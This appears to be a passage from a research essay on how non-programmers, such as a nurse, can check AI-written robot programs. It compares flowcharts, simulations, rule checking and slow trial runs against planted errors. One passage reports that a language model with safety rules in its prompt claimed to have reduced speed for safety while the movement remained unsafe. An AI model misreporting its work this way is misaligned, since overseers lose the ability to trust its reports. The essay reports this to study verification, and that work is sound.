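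Only seeing reasons both for and against an answer helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But people found one-sided reasons helpful more often (83% of the time, compared with 72%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Explanations had a better effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the US law-school admission test. When people saw a language model's explanation as well as its answer, they agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, up from 27.5%. The explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although more than half of the wrong answers still went uncorrected.

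The difference may be partly due to the kinds of question. Law-school questions mostly test reading and logic, so a careful reader can check an explanation against the text of the question. On physics questions, a reader who doesn't know the subject has little to check an explanation against.

### Making errors cheap to find

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In a simple form, a person checks when:

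chance of an error × chance that checking finds it × harm avoided > effort of checking

A clear flowchart makes checking easier and more likely to succeed, which should encourage people to check. But if its neatness makes an error seem unlikely, checking no longer seems worthwhile.

The researchers tested their argument in five maze studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually correctly. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either drawn on the maze or described in words (such as "left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

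On the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the path was drawn on the maze, but not when it was written out. On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no reliable difference compared with the suggestion alone. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people rarely approve an error they can plainly see.

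These results favour drawings, but the drawn path always matched the AI's answer, whereas a flowchart drawn by a language model may not match the code. The maze also showed people what counted as an error, because anybody can see that a path may not cross a wall. A flowchart doesn't show this, so people would have to compare it with the nurse's request, which covers only the details she mentioned. Software that can colour the exact place where a path goes wrong has already found the error, so a robot tool with that ability could reject the program by itself.

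Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people subject to such measures accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The measures therefore made people more cautious about approving answers in general. A compulsory pause before the "approve" button could have the same effect, which might be acceptable on a ward if rejecting a good program wastes only a few minutes.

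### Diagrams of an AI's reasoning

Two recent experiments compared diagrams with text for checking a language model's reasoning. Neither used programs, and their results differ.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text. Another saw a flow diagram whose boxes held the values and whose arrows showed how each led to the next. The remaining groups used interactive text or a code-like format.

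| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Flow diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The diagram did significantly better than ordinary text, but not significantly better than the other two interactive formats. All three interactive formats showed a summary of the problem and gave each value its own colour. Those features may explain much of the gain over ordinary text, and a numbered list of robot steps could include them too.

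The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. Nine of every ten solutions were faulty, so someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The diagram group's success in naming the faulty step shows that its members weren't doing this, but we can't tell how many good solutions they would have rejected if fewer solutions had been faulty.

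Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, tested more directly whether diagrams make people approve without checking. In their study, 204 US adults answered 15 puzzles. After each answer, they saw a language model's reasoning and could change their answer. The reasoning was wrong for five of the puzzles. About half the participants saw it as organised text. The others saw the same content as a graph, with statements in boxes and arrows showing which reasons supported or opposed them.

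On verbal puzzles, such as working out when somebody could have gone to the park, the graph reduced overreliance by 14 percentage points and increased how often people replaced wrong answers with right ones by 13 points. The benefit came from the hard puzzles and seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people found the graph more demanding and less satisfying than the text.

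On visual puzzles, where people had to complete a pattern of shapes, the graph made their judgement worse. The share of wrong answers they corrected fell by 23 points, and the share of right answers they rejected rose by 19 points. Yet they found the graph more satisfying, engaging and helpful than the text, and spent 28 seconds per puzzle with the graph, compared with 37 with the text.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph made people feel they understood, and that this feeling replaced checking. The faster answers and better ratings fit this explanation. But overreliance didn't rise significantly on the visual puzzles, and people became less willing to accept right answers. The graph therefore made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones without making them more willing to approve answers overall.

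The researchers think the graph suited puzzles made of logical steps but not puzzles that depend on looking at shapes. This agrees with cognitive fit theory, but a nurse may find a flowchart just as reassuring when it doesn't suit the question.

Ratings were a poor guide to performance in this experiment, since people preferred the graph on the puzzles where it worsened their performance. In the Buçinca study, too, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In the maths experiment, however, the flow diagram got both the highest satisfaction ratings and the best results. Tool makers therefore can't tell whether a display helps users by asking whether they like it.

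### What people report about their own checking

Surveys suggest that approving faulty AI work is common. Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026). All but one said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. About 93% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Those who said they read the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. Such surveys can't measure how often people approve faulty code, because they rely on memory and miss bugs that were never found.

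In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded their use of AI, mostly for planning and design rather than code. The students described stepping in 172 times. In 74% of these cases, the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too general or too complicated. In only 17% did the students think something was incorrect. The journals don't include errors the students missed, so it isn't clear whether incorrect output was rare or just harder to notice.

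### A flowchart compared with no check at all

The experiments leave a gap where the nurse should be.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Diagram tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | Programmers | Checks on code | No |
| Palod and colleagues | High-school graduates | Exam answers | No |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | US adults | Routes through mazes | Path drawn on the maze |
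| Zhou and colleagues | Undergraduates | Maths solutions | Flow diagram |
| Wang and colleagues | US adults | Answers to puzzles | Graph of an argument |

*Flowco* (2025) shows AI-written data-analysis code as a data-flow graph. A study with data science students concluded that this gives users useful ways to inspect and validate the code, but that finding doesn't measure how many errors they caught or missed.

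Defenders of flowcharts can also reply that these experiments make the wrong comparison. Participants had to judge every item, whatever the format. A nurse who can't read code may not look at it, just as most of the life scientists who used Alchemist never opened the code editor. A flowchart may lead her to do a check she would otherwise skip, rather than replace a better one.

The invented example supports this reply. With no review, all 20 faulty programs would run. Even the diagram that only raises approval stops nine of them. The text stops 12, but only if somebody reads it every time:

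faults caught = faulty programs × share of programs examined × detection rate when examined

If the nurse examined every flowchart but only half of the texts, she would catch nine faults with flowcharts (20 × 1 × 0.45) and six with text (20 × 0.5 × 0.6). She would catch more with flowcharts as long as she examined fewer than 75% of the texts. The maze studies make it plausible that people check more when checking is easy, but nobody has measured how often non-experts examine robot programs in either form.

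The reply fails if the flowchart replaces a better check. Suppose the hospital used to watch every new program in a slow trial run, which caught 15 of the 20 faulty ones. If it drops the trial because nurses now approve a flowchart, and the flowchart is the kind that only raises approval, 11 faulty programs reach patients instead of 5.

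## What catches the errors that a flowchart review misses?

A flowchart of the delivery program does not show the robot's speed near the bed, and it makes the missing time limit and the old sensor reading easy to overlook. Other checks examine other things, such as the computed movement, a run of the program, a list of rules, or the model's plan.

### Measuring the movement

RoboCritics, the tool by Kim and colleagues, runs a generated program on a simulated robot arm before the real arm moves. At a series of moments, the simulation records the time, the arm's joint angles, the position of each part and the distances between parts. Five checks then run on this record, and each returns "OK", "warning" or "error".

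| Check | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Collision | The gripper comes too close to an object or overlaps it |
| Joint speed | Part of the arm moves faster than the recommended speed or the robot's maximum |
| Workspace use | The arm sweeps through more than half of the permitted space or leaves it |
| Gripper pose | The gripper moves fast in the direction its fingers point, so it could stab somebody |
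| Pinch points | Two parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand |

The speed check is simple arithmetic. For each part of the arm, the software takes two neighbouring moments in the record and calculates:

speed = distance between the part's two positions ÷ time between them

If a part moves 3 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 0.6 metres per second, and the software goes on to the next part. If it moves 6 centimetres in that time, its speed is 1.2 metres per second. The recommended limit in one of the tool's messages is 1 metre per second, so the software would record a warning and continue. If any part exceeds the robot's maximum speed, the check stops and returns an error.

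The check uses this speed as a stand-in for how fast the joints turn, so it could miss a joint that spins quickly while the measured point beside it hardly moves.

When a check reports a problem, the user can press a "Fix" button. The software then sends the message to GPT-4o, which rewrites the program.

Kim and colleagues first tested whether they needed separate checks. In one version, they put the rules into the model's prompt and told it to correct any violations itself. In the other, the five checks examined the simulated movement and sent their findings back to the model. Each version had up to five attempts at each of three tasks. The checks then scored the programs, giving 2 points for "OK", 1 for a warning and 0 for an error, for a maximum of 10.

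| Task | Rules in the prompt | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 5 | 8 |
| Sorting | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing breakfast | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 6.3 | 7.7 |

When the rules were in its prompt, the model usually labeled the program finished after two or three attempts. It sometimes wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety even though the movement was still unsafe. The version with separate checks used all five attempts every time, so some of its advantage may come from the extra attempts. Neither version removed the pinch points. Kim and colleagues partly blame the small set of robot commands, which gave the model few other ways to move the arm.

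Eighteen people, aged 19 to 68, then had ten minutes for each of the three tasks. All of them could watch the simulation, and half also had the checks and the "Fix" button.

| Task | Mean score with checks | Mean score without checks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

The checks improved the scores on the first two tasks, but the difference on the third could easily be due to chance. The scores came from the same five checks that had guided one of the groups, and Kim and colleagues had not compared the checks' results with robotics experts' judgments. The result shows that people with the checks removed more of the problems the checks measure, but not that the robot did the right task, since an arm that put every apple in the wrong box could still score 10.

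The button also made it easy to accept fixes without thinking about them. One participant admitted to "being kind of lazy" and not analysing the fixes. Another found that a fix left the arm stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved over.

The checks account only for objects in a scene that the researchers entered by hand. To catch error D, in which the robot moves at corridor speed near the bed, a similar check would need the bed's position and a lower speed limit around it. A single limit for the whole hospital would not catch the error, because the same speed is acceptable in the corridor.

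### Watching a simulated run

Simulation can also let the user judge the robot's behaviour directly. *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins* (Gargioni, 2025) describes a tool in which non-experts define a task in a chat, review it as blocks and then watch a *digital twin*, a computer model of the robot, carry it out. Gargioni calls this last step essential for finding problems before the real robot runs, but reports no measurement of its effect.

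A simulated run shows how a fault changes what the robot does. With error A, the nurse would see the robot drive away from a waiting patient, which is probably easier to notice than two swapped labels. She also would not need to understand the program.

People watching a simulation still miss problems they can't judge by eye. In the RoboCritics study, participants without checks had the simulation, but their programs lost an average of between four and six of the ten points. A viewer can't easily tell 1.2 metres per second from 1, or see that a gap between two parts of the arm could trap a finger.

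Each run also follows only one route. To see all three routes through the delivery program, the nurse needs a run with a patient in Room 3, a run with an empty room and a run in which nobody at the pharmacy answers. Error B appears only in the last run, so simulation can reveal it only if she thinks to test for no answer or the tool includes that case.

### Checking rules on every route

Software can check routes through a program that nobody has thought of running. *Bounded model checking* tests a program against a stated rule on every possible run up to a set limit, such as a maximum number of loop repetitions. If a run breaks the rule, the software returns that run as a counterexample. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as part of a larger system.

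For the delivery robot, somebody might write these two rules.

```
1. The robot announces the medicine only if it has detected
   a person since it entered the room.
2. The robot never waits more than 5 minutes for an answer.
```

Error A breaks the first rule because the robot makes its announcement without having detected anyone. Error E breaks it too. The counterexample would be a run in which the sensor detects the pharmacist, Room 3 is empty and the robot announces the medicine anyway. Error B breaks the second rule, provided the software's input specifies that `ask` can wait forever.

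Rules of this kind suit requirements containing the word "never", which are laborious to confirm by following arrows.

Error C breaks neither rule, because the robot behaves correctly in Room 8. A third rule could specify Room 3, but if software wrote that rule from a misheard request, the rule would specify Room 8 too. As Yuan and colleagues point out, a checker can't determine whether a rule expresses what the user wants.

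The checker that Nie and colleagues built for household robots uses rules about the robot rather than the task. Before the robot moves, the software confirms that commands come in a permitted order and that their values are within range. It then follows the control flow step by step and compares each movement with the robot's map. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot carries out the steps that have passed, drives to the nearest point known to be reachable, and updates the map. Checking then continues. This can catch a blocked destination, which a flowchart of the program does not show.

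With this checker, more than 88% of the programs from each of five language models succeeded in 35 simulated tasks, while three methods without it stayed below 60%. On a real robot, the smallest model's success rate rose from 20% with no checks to 80%. The improvement can't all be attributed to the checker, because Nie and colleagues also had the models write in a simpler robot language with clearer error messages. A program could count as successful without doing what the user wanted. The checker doesn't yet handle surroundings that change unexpectedly, such as when a visitor steps into the robot's path.

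### Readable text with suspicious lines marked

Yuan and colleagues' full system, *verifiable literate programming*, combines such checks with human review. It translates Python code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, so the conditions, the values and the order of the steps come straight from the code. A language model supplies only short phrases for commands that would otherwise be hard to read. Part of the text for the copy of the delivery program with error C might look like this.

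```
If answer = "yes":
    Go to "Room 8"          <-- the request says Room 3
    If a person is detected:
        Say "Your medicine is here."
```

A language model finds the suspicious lines by dividing the request and the text into small pieces and linking those that belong together. An unlinked piece of the request may be a missing step, and an unlinked line of the text may be something the user never asked for. If two linked pieces seem to conflict, the model writes a question for the user. The nurse would read a few marked lines and the lines around them instead of the whole program.

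The study covered about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two experienced programmers judged that 82% of DeepSeek's bugs and 83% of Claude's were recognisable in the translated text. Requests that left something open caused nearly half of these bugs. But the programmers already knew what had gone wrong, so their judgements don't show how many bugs a nurse would find.

Across two models and two sets of programming tasks, the system raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%. Most of these results came from a language model that played the user and could see the correct solution, which a nurse would not have. The main user study included only eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. Their pass rate with the system fell between the simulated results for the two models.

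Marking lines seems to matter. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 92% to 72% without the links between request and text. Answering the questions takes effort, though. With GPT-5.4, users had to answer about nine per ordinary task and 86 per task in a set of complex finance programs. About a third of the questions on ordinary tasks led to no change in the code.

Many of the remaining failures involved requirements that the request never mentioned. Error B is a borderline case. Neither the request nor the program contains a time limit, so there is nothing to link. But the system also looks up each command's documentation and asks about unclear special cases. If `ask` were documented as waiting forever by default, the system might ask the nurse about that.

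### Showing the values in between

A program's description can sound right while its results are wrong. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spreadsheet user who asks a language model for a column of people's initials. According to the description, the code joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names, which is what the user wanted. But two of the eleven people have no middle name, and the code leaves their initials blank.

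ColDeco, an Excel add-in, helps people find such faults without reading code. It can split a calculation into extra columns that show the value after each step. It also groups rows that the program handles the same way and shows one example from each group. Here it produces one group of nine rows with initials and another of two rows without, so the fault stands out even in a long table.

The delivery program has no spreadsheet, but simulated runs could serve as the rows. The summary for error E might look like this.

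| Sensor reading at the pharmacy | Room 3 | What the robot does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody | Patient present | Announces the medicine | Yes |
| Somebody | Empty | Announces the medicine | No |
| Nobody | Patient present | Takes the medicine back | No |
| Nobody | Empty | Takes the medicine back | Yes |

A nurse who watched only the first run would see nothing wrong. The table shows her that the robot's action depends on the pharmacy, not on Room 3.

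In a study with 24 spreadsheet users of varying expertise, Ferdowsi and colleagues found that participants could use the tool to find faults in AI-written code. They liked the extra columns but wanted to know how the tool chose its example rows. That matters because the examples cover only what is in the data. If everybody in the spreadsheet had a middle name, there would be no second group. Similarly, no row will show error B if nobody simulates silence at the pharmacy.

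### Correcting the plan before the code exists

Some errors begin with a misunderstanding of the request, which the user can correct before the model writes any code. *NeuroSync* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the user a graph of the tasks that the model has inferred from the request. The user can delete, add or reword tasks, and the model then writes code to match. In the paper's example, a journalism student wants a program that collects news articles. She removes a content-safety step she never asked for and adds one that extracts the headings.

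Twelve postgraduates with little coding experience used NeuroSync's editable graph for one task and an ordinary chat with commented code for another. On average, they took 13.9 minutes and made 1.3 requests to the model with the graph, compared with 23.8 minutes and 3.9 requests with the chat. Zhang and colleagues did not test a graph that people could see but not edit, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from seeing the plan rather than editing it. They also planted no errors, and a member of the team told participants whether their finished programs met the requirements. The shorter times therefore don't measure how many errors people would have caught alone.

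For the nurse, such a graph could reveal that the software misheard the room number. But it shows only the model's plan for the code, so it would not reveal the error if the model then swapped two branches when writing the code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users have to deal with faults in the code themselves. A flowchart derived from the finished code would show such errors, and software could mark where that flowchart differs from the approved plan.

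### A slow run on the real robot

Factories can also try out a program on the robot itself at low speed. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires a reduced-speed function, capped at 250 millimetres per second. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* adds that a lockable selector should keep this slow manual mode separate from automatic operation. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), which came out before the new edition, explained that a safety function must monitor the speed in this mode for all but the weakest robots.

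The low speed gives people time to react:

distance before a person reacts = speed × reaction time

If a person takes half a second to react, a robot moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres in that time, and one moving at 1 metre per second travels 50 centimetres. Both then travel further while braking. The standard also covers an enabling function, typically a switch that the operator must keep pressed. The robot stops when the operator releases it.

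A slow run uses the real furniture, sensors and gripper, so it can reveal faults that a simulation leaves out. Like a simulation, it covers one route at a time. It can also hide faults such as Error D, which disappears at 250 millimetres per second because the robot never reaches its corridor speed. The standard also includes a manual high-speed mode, but people have less time to stop the robot at higher speed.

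These rules don't cover the nurse's robot, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* excludes healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of moving platforms. A hospital could still use slow trial runs, although a 30-metre trip would take two minutes at the factory speed limit. I found no measurement of how many errors slow trial runs catch, so the case for them rests on industrial practice rather than on experiments like those with diagrams.

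### Matching the checks to the planted errors

Nobody has tried all these checks on the delivery program, so the entries below follow from how each one works.

| Check | A: swapped branches | B: no time limit | C: Room 8 | D: speed near the bed | E: old reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement checks | No | No | No | Yes, with a lower limit around the bed | No |
| Watched simulation | Yes, in any run that reaches the room | In a run without an answer | If the viewer notices the room | Only if the speed looks wrong | In two of the four cases |
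| Stated rules | Yes, with rule 1 | Yes, with rule 2 | Only with a rule naming the right room | No, as the program sets no speed | Yes, with rule 1 |
| Text with marked lines | Probably | If the documentation prompts a question | Yes, unless the software misheard the request | No | Possibly |
| Values in between | Yes | In a run without an answer | If the reader notices the room | No | Yes |
| Editable plan | Only if the plan contains the swap | If the user thinks of it | If the plan says Room 8 | No | No |
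| Slow trial run | Yes, in any run that reaches the room | In a run without an answer | If the viewer notices the room | No, as the low speed hides it | In two of the four cases |

Automated checks compare the program with something explicit, such as a speed limit, a rule or the wording of the request, so they can't use a wish that the nurse hasn't expressed. Suppose the program follows her request exactly and brings the medicine back whenever Room 3 is empty. When she follows the flowchart arrow marked "nobody", she may remember that this patient is often at physiotherapy and decide that the robot should wait ten minutes before returning.

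A simulation or a trial could prompt the same thought only if the room was empty in that run, whereas the flowchart always shows the branch. Structured text and an editable plan can also show every branch, and no experiment has compared them with a flowchart for reminding people of what they forgot to ask for.
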